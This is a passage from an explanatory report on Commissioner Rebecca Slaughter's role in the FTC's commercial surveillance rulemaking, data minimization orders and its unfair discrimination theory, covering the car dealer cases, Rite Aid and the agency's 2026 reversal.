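Slaughter acted on this in March 2021, when, as acting chair, she created a rulemaking group in the general counsel's office. The Commission adopted new rulemaking procedures on 1 July, two weeks after Khan took over. Slaughter wrote a statement explaining them, which Khan and Chopra joined. Phillips and his fellow Republican Christine Wilson dissented because they thought the changes sped up regulation at the expense of public input and a full record.

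The strongest evidence of Slaughter's influence on any part of the data agenda is that she had proposed a specific change before Khan arrived, and Khan signed her explanation of it. Slaughter had complained of "self-imposed" hurdles, and Khan (2025) used the same term in *Fireside Chat at the Brookings Institution*, where she counted the removal of "self-imposed red tape" among her achievements as chair. Khan said that the FTC had since completed more than half a dozen new rules, including bans on fake reviews and on impersonating the government.

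By then, others were also asking for a data rule. In September 2021, nine Democratic senators urged the FTC to act, and the advocacy group Accountable Tech petitioned it to ban surveillance advertising. Three more groups wrote to Khan in May 2022. Angel (2026), who analysed 112 official FTC documents from May 2018 to January 2025, traces the agency's turn towards data-driven harms to institutional and social forces that predate Khan's leadership. This is consistent with Slaughter having influenced the agency, but also with her having been one advocate in a broader movement.

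### The 2022 notice

The Commission approved the notice on 11 August 2022 over the dissents of both Republicans, so it needed Slaughter's vote to pass. It was an advance notice, the first step in Section 18 rulemaking, and proposed no rule. It consisted largely of 95 questions about "commercial surveillance", which the FTC defined as collecting, analysing, keeping, transferring or making money from consumer data.

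Eight of the questions concerned minimization. In one, the FTC asked whether companies should collect and use data only as needed to deliver "the specific service that a given individual consumer explicitly seeks", or for compatible purposes. That is close to the definition Slaughter had given ten months earlier, though Access Now and others had used similar language. In another, it asked whether minimization would "unduly hamper" algorithms that learn from data. The FTC also cited her 2019 remark that consent is illusory, her second October speech and her Yale paper.

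The FTC asked how it should decide which uses of data are compatible with a service, and whether it had the resources to check. A flashlight app clearly doesn't need a user's location, but it is harder to say whether a music service needs a record of every song a person skipped. The service might use that record to recommend songs, detect fraud or train a model that it later sells to someone else. Khan raised the same problem and asked how other jurisdictions had managed to police data minimization.

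Khan's own statement overlaps with Slaughter's argument, but Khan may well have reached her view of consent independently. She wrote that the limits of notice and consent called into question "procedural protections" in general, because such protections don't address whether companies should be collecting certain data in the first place. She cited the privacy scholars Woodrow Hartzog, Neil Richards and Daniel Solove for this point, and Slaughter for a different one, the FTC's legal authority to write rules, which she said Slaughter had explained "cogently".

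Slaughter thanked Khan for "pushing this project across the starting line" and said the final text reflected Khan's and Bedoya's expertise and vision. The staff she named included Janice Kopec, her co-author on the Yale paper, and James Trilling, who had signed the Everalbum settlement for the agency. Bedoya credited Slaughter's "early vision" and Khan's leadership in moving the effort forward. These are courtesies among allies, but they agree that Slaughter pressed for the proceeding first and Khan got it under way.

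### The Republican objections

Phillips thought that the notice turned the Commission into a legislature. He argued that companies could not tell from 95 open-ended questions what rule they might face, and that the FTC was considering limits on practices it had never challenged. For instance, it had never brought a case alleging that targeted advertising was unfair in itself. He found it paternalistic to override adults' consent, and pointed out that COPPA and the GDPR both still rely on consent. But he said he would have been more sympathetic to a narrower privacy rule that put some limits on data collection based on the data's sensitivity.

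Wilson had been willing to consider a privacy rule when Congress was not acting on privacy. By August 2022 a bipartisan bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, was headed to the House floor, and she feared that its opponents would use the FTC's proceeding as an excuse not to pass it.

Slaughter replied that she would prefer a law too, and that the public record would help Congress write one. She had worked in the Senate and knew how often bills fail. She thought the worst outcome would be for the FTC never to start and Congress never to pass anything. Bedoya went further and promised not to vote for any rule that overlapped with the bill if it passed, but it did not pass. Another bipartisan draft in 2024 would have made the FTC drop the proceeding, according to the R Street Institute, but Congress did not enact that bill either.

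Slaughter repeated a concession from her Yale paper that a rule could not apply to lawful conduct. "We cannot invent the law here," she wrote. But she rejected the argument that the data economy was too important for the FTC to regulate. The agency's franchise rule already governed a sector that employed more than 8 million people.

This answers the charge that the FTC can't write rules for big industries, but not Phillips's narrower point about experience. To adopt a minimization rule, the FTC would have had to show that collecting unneeded data is unfair even when a company admits to it, whereas the flashlight case had been about deception. In February 2024 a federal judge let the FTC's case against the data broker Kochava go ahead and, as Khan described it, accepted for the first time that an invasion of privacy can itself count as injury under the FTC Act. That helped with one element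 of unfairness, but the agency would still have had to show that the injury outweighed the benefits.

The rule would also have had to survive review by the Supreme Court. Six weeks before the notice, the justices had held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of major economic and political significance. The Federalist Society's *Return of the National Nanny* predicted that a majority of the Court would probably reject even a much narrower surveillance rule. Slaughter argued that defining unfair practices was the FTC's central job and not a new one. No court has decided between these views, because the FTC never finished a rule.

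### Minimization in individual orders

The FTC received more than 10,000 comments by the end of November 2022. Slaughter defended the rulemaking process to the advertising industry, saying that the agency "can't take action based on vibes" and needed a record, according to AdExchanger's *Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter Clears The Air About The FTC’s ‘Scary’ Rulemaking Process*. The same article advised companies to read the FTC's recent orders to learn its priorities, and named the case against Uber's subsidiary Drizly as the one about data minimization.

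In both October speeches, Slaughter had suggested putting minimization terms in orders. Three later settlements show how far the Commission went.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Limits on data | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drizly, alcohol delivery (2022) | Weak security exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers | Destroy data it does not need to serve customers; in future, collect only what a published schedule justifies | 4–0 |
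| X-Mode, location data broker (2024) | Sold location data that could reveal visits to clinics and places of worship | Stop selling sensitive location data; delete past location data unless people consent or it is made anonymous or non-sensitive | 3–0 |
| Blackbaud, software for charities (2024) | Weak security, and kept data for years longer than necessary | Delete data it no longer needs; set a schedule for deleting the rest | 3–0 |

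Drizly's order comes closest to what Slaughter wanted, because it restricts collection. The FTC had ordered companies to delete illegally obtained data since at least 2015, but Drizly also had to destroy data that it had obtained lawfully and did not need. The order is still looser than her definition, because Drizly writes the schedule that lists its purposes for collecting data, and those purposes need not be something the customer asked for. The order also binds Drizly's chief executive if he later runs another company that handles many people's data. Wilson objected to that part but voted for the settlement, so minimization terms could win a Republican vote in a single case even though a rule could not.

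The other two orders are further from her proposal. The Blackbaud order limits how long the company keeps data but not what it collects. The X-Mode order restricts what the company may sell and still lets it keep old data with consent, which Slaughter had called illusory. The Drizly and Blackbaud cases also rest on a more conventional reason for minimization than hers: hackers can't steal data a company has deleted. Neither Drizly nor Blackbaud made its money from advertising profiles, the business she hoped to disable.

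Khan wrote the Commission's statements on X-Mode and Blackbaud, and Slaughter and Bedoya joined them. Slaughter's vote was not decisive in either case. At Brookings, Khan described a general preference for orders with clear bans and real protections over orders that generate paperwork, and data minimization terms fit that preference. Slaughter had asked for such terms a year before Drizly, so it is plausible that she had some influence, but the orders are at least as much Khan's work.

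### What was left by 2026

In January 2025, Khan listed the rules from her time as chair, and none dealt with commercial surveillance. The FTC had not publicly moved beyond the advance notice of proposed rulemaking on that subject, and Slaughter was out of office two months later.

The FTC may have continued some of the work without publishing it. At a Senate hearing on 15 April 2026, Senator Ted Cruz asked Chairman Andrew Ferguson about a proposed rule on "AI and algorithmic pricing" that the FTC had worked on under Biden but never published. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Ferguson said the details were privileged but that the economists' preliminary analysis found the costs "staggering". Cruz cited press reports that put them at more than $65 billion over ten years.

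It isn't clear whether the draft rule came out of the FTC's 2022 advance notice. A proposed rule is the next step after such a notice, and the FTC had asked in 2022 about automated decisions and pricing. But Cruz compared the draft to Colorado's AI law and the European Union's AI Act, and neither he nor Ferguson mentioned the 2022 notice or data minimization in that exchange. So the $65 billion is not an estimate of what Slaughter's proposal would have cost. Costs alone also can't show whether a rule is worthwhile, and neither man said what benefits the economists had found.

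Ferguson remains open to rulemaking. At the same hearing, he said the FTC might need a rule on direct selling to get money back for consumers after *AMG Capital*. Slaughter had given a similar reason for starting the data proceeding. The day before the hearing, the FTC had announced an advance notice on grocery delivery fees, with questions about personalized pricing.

Ferguson's approach to data is closer to the one Slaughter wanted to replace. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the consumer protection bureau under Ferguson, told the advertising body that had hosted Slaughter's first October speech that individuals and families, rather than government, understand which products are best for them. In August 2026 the agency proposed a policy on companies that use personal data to set individual prices. IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools* reports that Ferguson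 said the FTC could not ban the practice in all circumstances, but that businesses might break the law if they failed to tell consumers how they used the data.

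## How did the FTC come to treat discrimination as unfair, and how long did that last?

The FTC first charged a company with unfair discrimination under Section 5 in October 2022, and it renounced the theory in August 2026. Rohit Chopra had set out the theory in 2020, and Slaughter endorsed it the same day. She argued in her Yale paper for applying it to algorithms, and cast one of the three votes for the first complaint that used it. The FTC used it only against companies that settled, so no court ruled on it. Most of them were car dealers whose salespeople charged some customers more, which did not involve AI. In its main case about a biased algorithm, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC relied on the safer claim that the company had not taken reasonable care.

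### Discrimination under the unfairness test

A private coding school might pick students with a model trained on its past graduates, most of them men, and the model might learn to give lower scores to applicants who went to women's colleges. Title IX, the main federal ban on sex discrimination in education, would not apply if the school received no federal money. Slaughter wanted Section 5 to cover cases like this.

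The FTC would first have to show a substantial injury. It could run the same applications through the model with the colleges' names changed and see who got in. A lost place would be harder to value, because some rejected applicants would have dropped out or found an equally good course. Applicants could not avoid a penalty they did not know about. The school might reply that they could have applied elsewhere, but applying elsewhere would not help if its rivals used similar software.

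The case would probably depend on the model's benefits. The school would say that its model is cheap and finds students who finish the course. If the disputed practice is using the model at all, those benefits are real and the school could win. If the disputed practice is marking down women's colleges, the school has to show what it would lose by removing that feature, which may be very little.

Slaughter had these hurdles in mind when she called unfairness "an imperfect tool", but she wanted the FTC to use it aggressively. One advantage for her purposes was that the test does not require intent, so the FTC would not have to prove that anyone at the school meant to exclude women.

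### Where the theory came from

In May 2020 the FTC settled with Liberty Chevrolet, a New York dealership trading as Bronx Honda. According to the complaint, the dealership and its general manager told staff to charge Black and Hispanic customers more, on the grounds that these customers had limited education, and not to try it with white customers. ECOA bans such deliberate discrimination in lending. *FTC Nails Bronx Honda and General Manager for Discrimination and Deception* (Noonan, 2020) reports a settlement of $1.5 million.

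Chopra used the Bronx Honda case to argue that the FTC should apply disparate impact analysis and its unfairness authority to discrimination in other parts of the economy. His example was a rideshare app whose algorithm charged women more than men for similar rides at night. He reasoned that direct evidence of racist intent is rare and that machine learning can turn ordinary data into proxies for race. The law firm Hudson Cook objected that Bronx Honda had not used a discriminatory algorithm. Chopra could cite a partial precedent in the FTC's 2016 report on big data, which said Section 5 might apply to selling data for a discriminatory purpose.

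*Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (Slaughter, 2020) is mostly about a different proposal, a rule to limit dealer markup. When a dealer arranges a loan, the lender quotes a rate based on the borrower's risk, and the dealer can add up to 2.5 percentage points and keep the proceeds. Slaughter endorsed Chopra's unfairness theory in one bracketed sentence, and only for discriminatory pricing that results from dealer markup.

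Slaughter had better evidence than Chopra, though, for judging companies by results. Bronx Honda's Black customers paid 19 basis points more than similar white customers. The gap was 29 basis points at Ally Bank, which financed loans through dealers and did not know borrowers' race. Giving salespeople discretion had produced a bigger gap than ordering them to discriminate. "Impact, more than intent, should be the guide for our policymaking," she wrote.

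The theory next appeared in staff guidance in April 2021, while Slaughter was acting chair. Elisa Jillson, a staff attorney, warned in an official blog post that the FTC Act prohibits selling or using racially biased algorithms, as The Next Web's *US companies need to hold themselves accountable for racist algorithms* (2021) reported. A year earlier, the head of the consumer protection bureau under Simons had written that the FTC could use ECOA against lenders whose reliance on postcodes had a disparate impact. Jillson's post went further because the FTC Act covers far more than lending. The law firm Wiley, in *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement*, called the post a step forward on one of Slaughter's main priorities.

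Slaughter then cited Jillson's post in her Yale paper to support treating discrimination as unfair. Her own staff had published that guidance while she ran the agency. It was not binding, and no court had approved the theory.

### The car dealers

The FTC's next chance to use the theory came in March 2022, in a case against Napleton, a large dealership group that it accused of charging Black customers more. Khan wrote a statement, which Slaughter joined, arguing that the complaint should have included an unfair discrimination count. The complaint lacked that count because Chopra had left and the four remaining commissioners had deadlocked on including it. The ECOA charge went ahead with Republican support.

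Bedoya's arrival in May gave the Democrats a majority. In October they added a count titled "Unfair Discrimination" to the complaint against Passport, a dealership group in the Washington area. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) called the count "the real bombshell". Both Republicans opposed it, so it needed Slaughter's vote as well as Khan's and Bedoya's.

Passport's standard markup was 2 percentage points. Employees could lower it if a customer had a competing offer or a limit on monthly payments, and they were supposed to record the reason on a form for a colleague to review. According to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2022), the company ignored these rules, and Black and Latino customers paid higher markups on average. They also paid extra inspection and preparation fees more often.

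| Dealer | Extra cost alleged, compared with similar white customers | Settlement | Unfair discrimination count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Chevrolet (May 2020) | About $163 in interest for Black customers, $211 for Hispanic customers | $1.5 million | No |
| Napleton (March 2022) | Higher financing charges for Black customers | $10 million | No, after a 2–2 split |
| Passport (October 2022) | $291 in interest for Black customers, $235 for Latino customers | More than $3.3 million | Yes |
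| Coulter (15 August 2024) | Nearly $1,200 in interest and add-ons for Latino customers | $2.6 million | Yes |
| Asbury (16 August 2024) | Conduct much like Coulter's | None; Asbury chose to litigate | No |

These cases were about what car dealers charged for loans and extras. The settlements also covered other offences, such as false advertised prices and add-ons that customers had not agreed to, so the amounts paid do not reflect discrimination alone. Between Passport and Coulter, the FTC used the theory in two more complaints, against Rhinelander Auto Center, a Wisconsin dealer, and FloatMe, a cash advance app. The FTC then had only three commissioners, all Democrats, so Slaughter's vote was not decisive.

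### Phillips's objections and the majority's reply

Phillips supported the ECOA charge against Passport. He thought the unfairness count was gratuitous because it covered the same conduct and could not bring in more money or a stronger order. In his view, the majority had included it only to announce that the FTC now policed discrimination. Wilson agreed with him on the merits, according to Kelley Drye's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness*, though she devoted most of her statement to whether the FTC had enough evidence to hold individuals liable.

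Phillips wrote that when Congress bans discrimination, it uses the word "discrimination", names the protected traits and says where the ban applies, such as jobs, housing or credit. Section 5 does none of this, so the FTC itself would have to decide which differences between groups were illegal. He imagined cases against a dating service that lets users choose partners by religion, or a music service whose algorithm recommends more men than women. Chopra had described unfairness as a way to fill gaps in discrimination law, but Phillips thought Congress had left those gaps on purpose. For example, Congress chose to limit Title IX to schools that take federal money, and a case against the coding school would override that choice.

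Phillips also thought the majority had misapplied the unfairness test. A disparate impact case normally begins with a neutral policy, such as a height requirement for a job. Under the Fair Housing Act, the defendant can justify its policy by showing a legitimate need, and the plaintiff must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need. In Passport, the majority treated the disparity itself as the unfair practice. That left no benefit to weigh against the harm, because charging Black customers more has no benefit of its own.

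The Democrats called their theory a "straightforward application" of Section 5. They defended it at more length two years later, when the Republican Melissa Holyoak dissented from the same count in Coulter. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024), in *Joint Statement*, asked which part of the test she thought was missing: that Latino customers were hurt, that they could not have avoided the higher charges, or that charging them more had no benefits. They added that one course of conduct often breaks two laws, and that a company should not escape Section 5 because it has also violated ECOA.

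They were right about the overlap between the two laws, but their question about benefits had the flaw Phillips had identified, because it assumed that the practice at issue was charging Latinos more. The FTC could have challenged the dealers' policy of letting salespeople set markups with little supervision, and weighed the policy's harm against whatever customers gained from haggling. It might well have won that way against Passport, which ignored its own safeguards. In the Coulter statement, the majority also did not say which traits Section 5 protects.

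### The Texas ruling and the Asbury complaint

By the time of Coulter, a federal judge in Texas had rejected nearly the same theory. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Chopra then ran, said that discrimination could be an unfair practice under its own statute, whose definition of unfairness Congress had modelled on the FTC's. The US Chamber of Commerce sued and won in 2023. The judge held that such a sweeping power needed clear language from Congress, and that Congress had shown it knew how to grant power over discrimination when it gave the CFPB authority to enforce ECOA. The statute also did not define protected groups or defences.

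The ruling did not bind the FTC, but its reasoning could easily apply to Section 5. The CFPB appealed, then dropped the appeal in April 2025 after the change of administration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

The FTC accused Coulter of unfair discrimination on 15 August 2024 and Asbury of very similar conduct the next day, but left the unfairness count out of the Asbury complaint. Coulter had settled, while Asbury intended to litigate. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) concluded that the majority did not want a court to examine its theory. He described a loop in which the Commission accuses a company, the company settles to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, and the Commission cites the settlement as precedent against the next company. He found only three earlier complaints that supported the unfairness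 count against Coulter, all filed since 2022 on party-line votes.

Ferguson's inference about why the majority left the count out of Asbury is hard to avoid. A more charitable explanation is that the count would have added little to the remedy while risking a damaging loss in court, but it added just as little in Coulter, where the majority included it. The FTC also never tried the theory where Chopra and Slaughter thought it was most needed, since ECOA already banned the discrimination in both Passport and Coulter.

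### Rite Aid

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, it built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the system matched a customer to someone in the database, employees followed the customer, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. Thousands of the matches were wrong. The FTC said the system flagged one person more than 900 times in less than a week, in stores from coast to coast. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

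The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system was more likely to produce false matches in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. About 80 percent of the company's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but it concentrated the technology in its other stores, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. Rite Aid also made no effort to find out whether race or gender affected the error rate, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the complaint.

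Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) describes the FTC's count against Rite Aid as an unfair facial recognition practice. The FTC did not plead "unfair discrimination". In effect, it accused the company of using a risky technology without reasonable precautions, and treated the greater danger to some groups as one of the risks the company had failed to consider.

This avoided most of Phillips's objections. A white customer wrongly identified as a thief was injured too, so the FTC did not need a list of protected traits. Rite Aid could claim a benefit from catching shoplifters, but hardly any from failing to check whether its system worked. The company agreed to settle, but said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and had used the technology in only a limited number of stores, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition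 ban* (2023).

The proposed order would bar Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and require it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had built with them. If the company later used a similar system, it would have to tell customers when it enrolled them or acted on a match, investigate their complaints, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks.

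The vote in December 2023 was 3–0, but Bedoya was the commissioner most closely associated with the case. He had studied police use of facial recognition before joining the FTC. In his own statement, he encouraged companies to test and monitor their systems, according to DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024). He also urged legislators who wanted stronger limits on biometric surveillance to write them into law, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. Slaughter had argued for testing two years earlier, and the allegations closely fit her category of inadequate testing. But Bedoya could have reached the same view without her, and the agency's staff already had experience in this area. Robin Wetherill, one of the principal attorneys, had also worked on Everalbum.

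### The reversal

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. In July the FTC, now under Ferguson, withdrew the ECOA discrimination charge against Asbury because it lacked evidence of intentional discrimination. On 7 August 2026, the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to adopt the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*.

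The FTC said it would no longer bring disparate impact cases under any law, or discrimination cases of any kind under Section 5. Even if the coding school openly rejected women, the FTC would not call that an unfair practice. It will still use ECOA against lenders that discriminate on purpose, so it could bring the Bronx Honda case today.

On Section 5, the Commission largely repeated the arguments of Phillips and the Texas judge. In tracing the theory's origins, it quoted Chopra at length and mentioned Slaughter only for joining Khan's statements. It also argued that fear of disparate impact claims pushes companies to even out their results by race, and that doing so is itself discrimination. That is a real danger if equal results are a company's only defence. But a car dealer can charge everyone the same markup without knowing anyone's race, and Slaughter had wanted to eliminate discretionary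 markups.

The Commission had a stronger complaint about evidence. Outside mortgages, enforcers often have to guess borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, and critics say this method has high error rates for minorities. Slaughter proposed that lenders collect data on borrowers' race and test themselves for discrimination, which would have reduced the guesswork. The FTC now gives lenders less reason to do either.

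Giving up disparate impact under ECOA was a bigger break with the past. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had written that every court that had considered the question accepted such claims. The FTC replied in 2026 that no appeals court had held that ECOA allows them, and that no court had applied the test the Supreme Court set out in a 2015 housing case. The CFPB removed disparate impact from its own ECOA regulation in April 2026, and opponents are challenging that change in court.

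The FTC also agreed to modify some compliance obligations for Napleton, Passport and a person formerly associated with Coulter. Those obligations had included statistical requirements related to disparate impact, according to CBT News' *FTC ends disparate-impact discrimination claims, revises dealer compliance obligations* (2026). Napleton had never faced an unfairness count, so the change to its obligations reflects the new reading of ECOA.

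The advocacy group Free Press, in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, called the policy an attack on civil rights enforcement. The policy does not prevent states from bringing disparate impact cases under their own laws, and New York and New Jersey still recognize such claims in lending. A future Commission could reverse the policy, but it would then have to persuade judges who could rely on the Texas decision.

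The FTC did not include Rite Aid among the unfair discrimination cases it disowned. The agency could still use Section 5 against a company that relies on an inaccurate algorithm without testing it, as long as the claim is based on the algorithm's errors and not on the race or sex of the people harmed.
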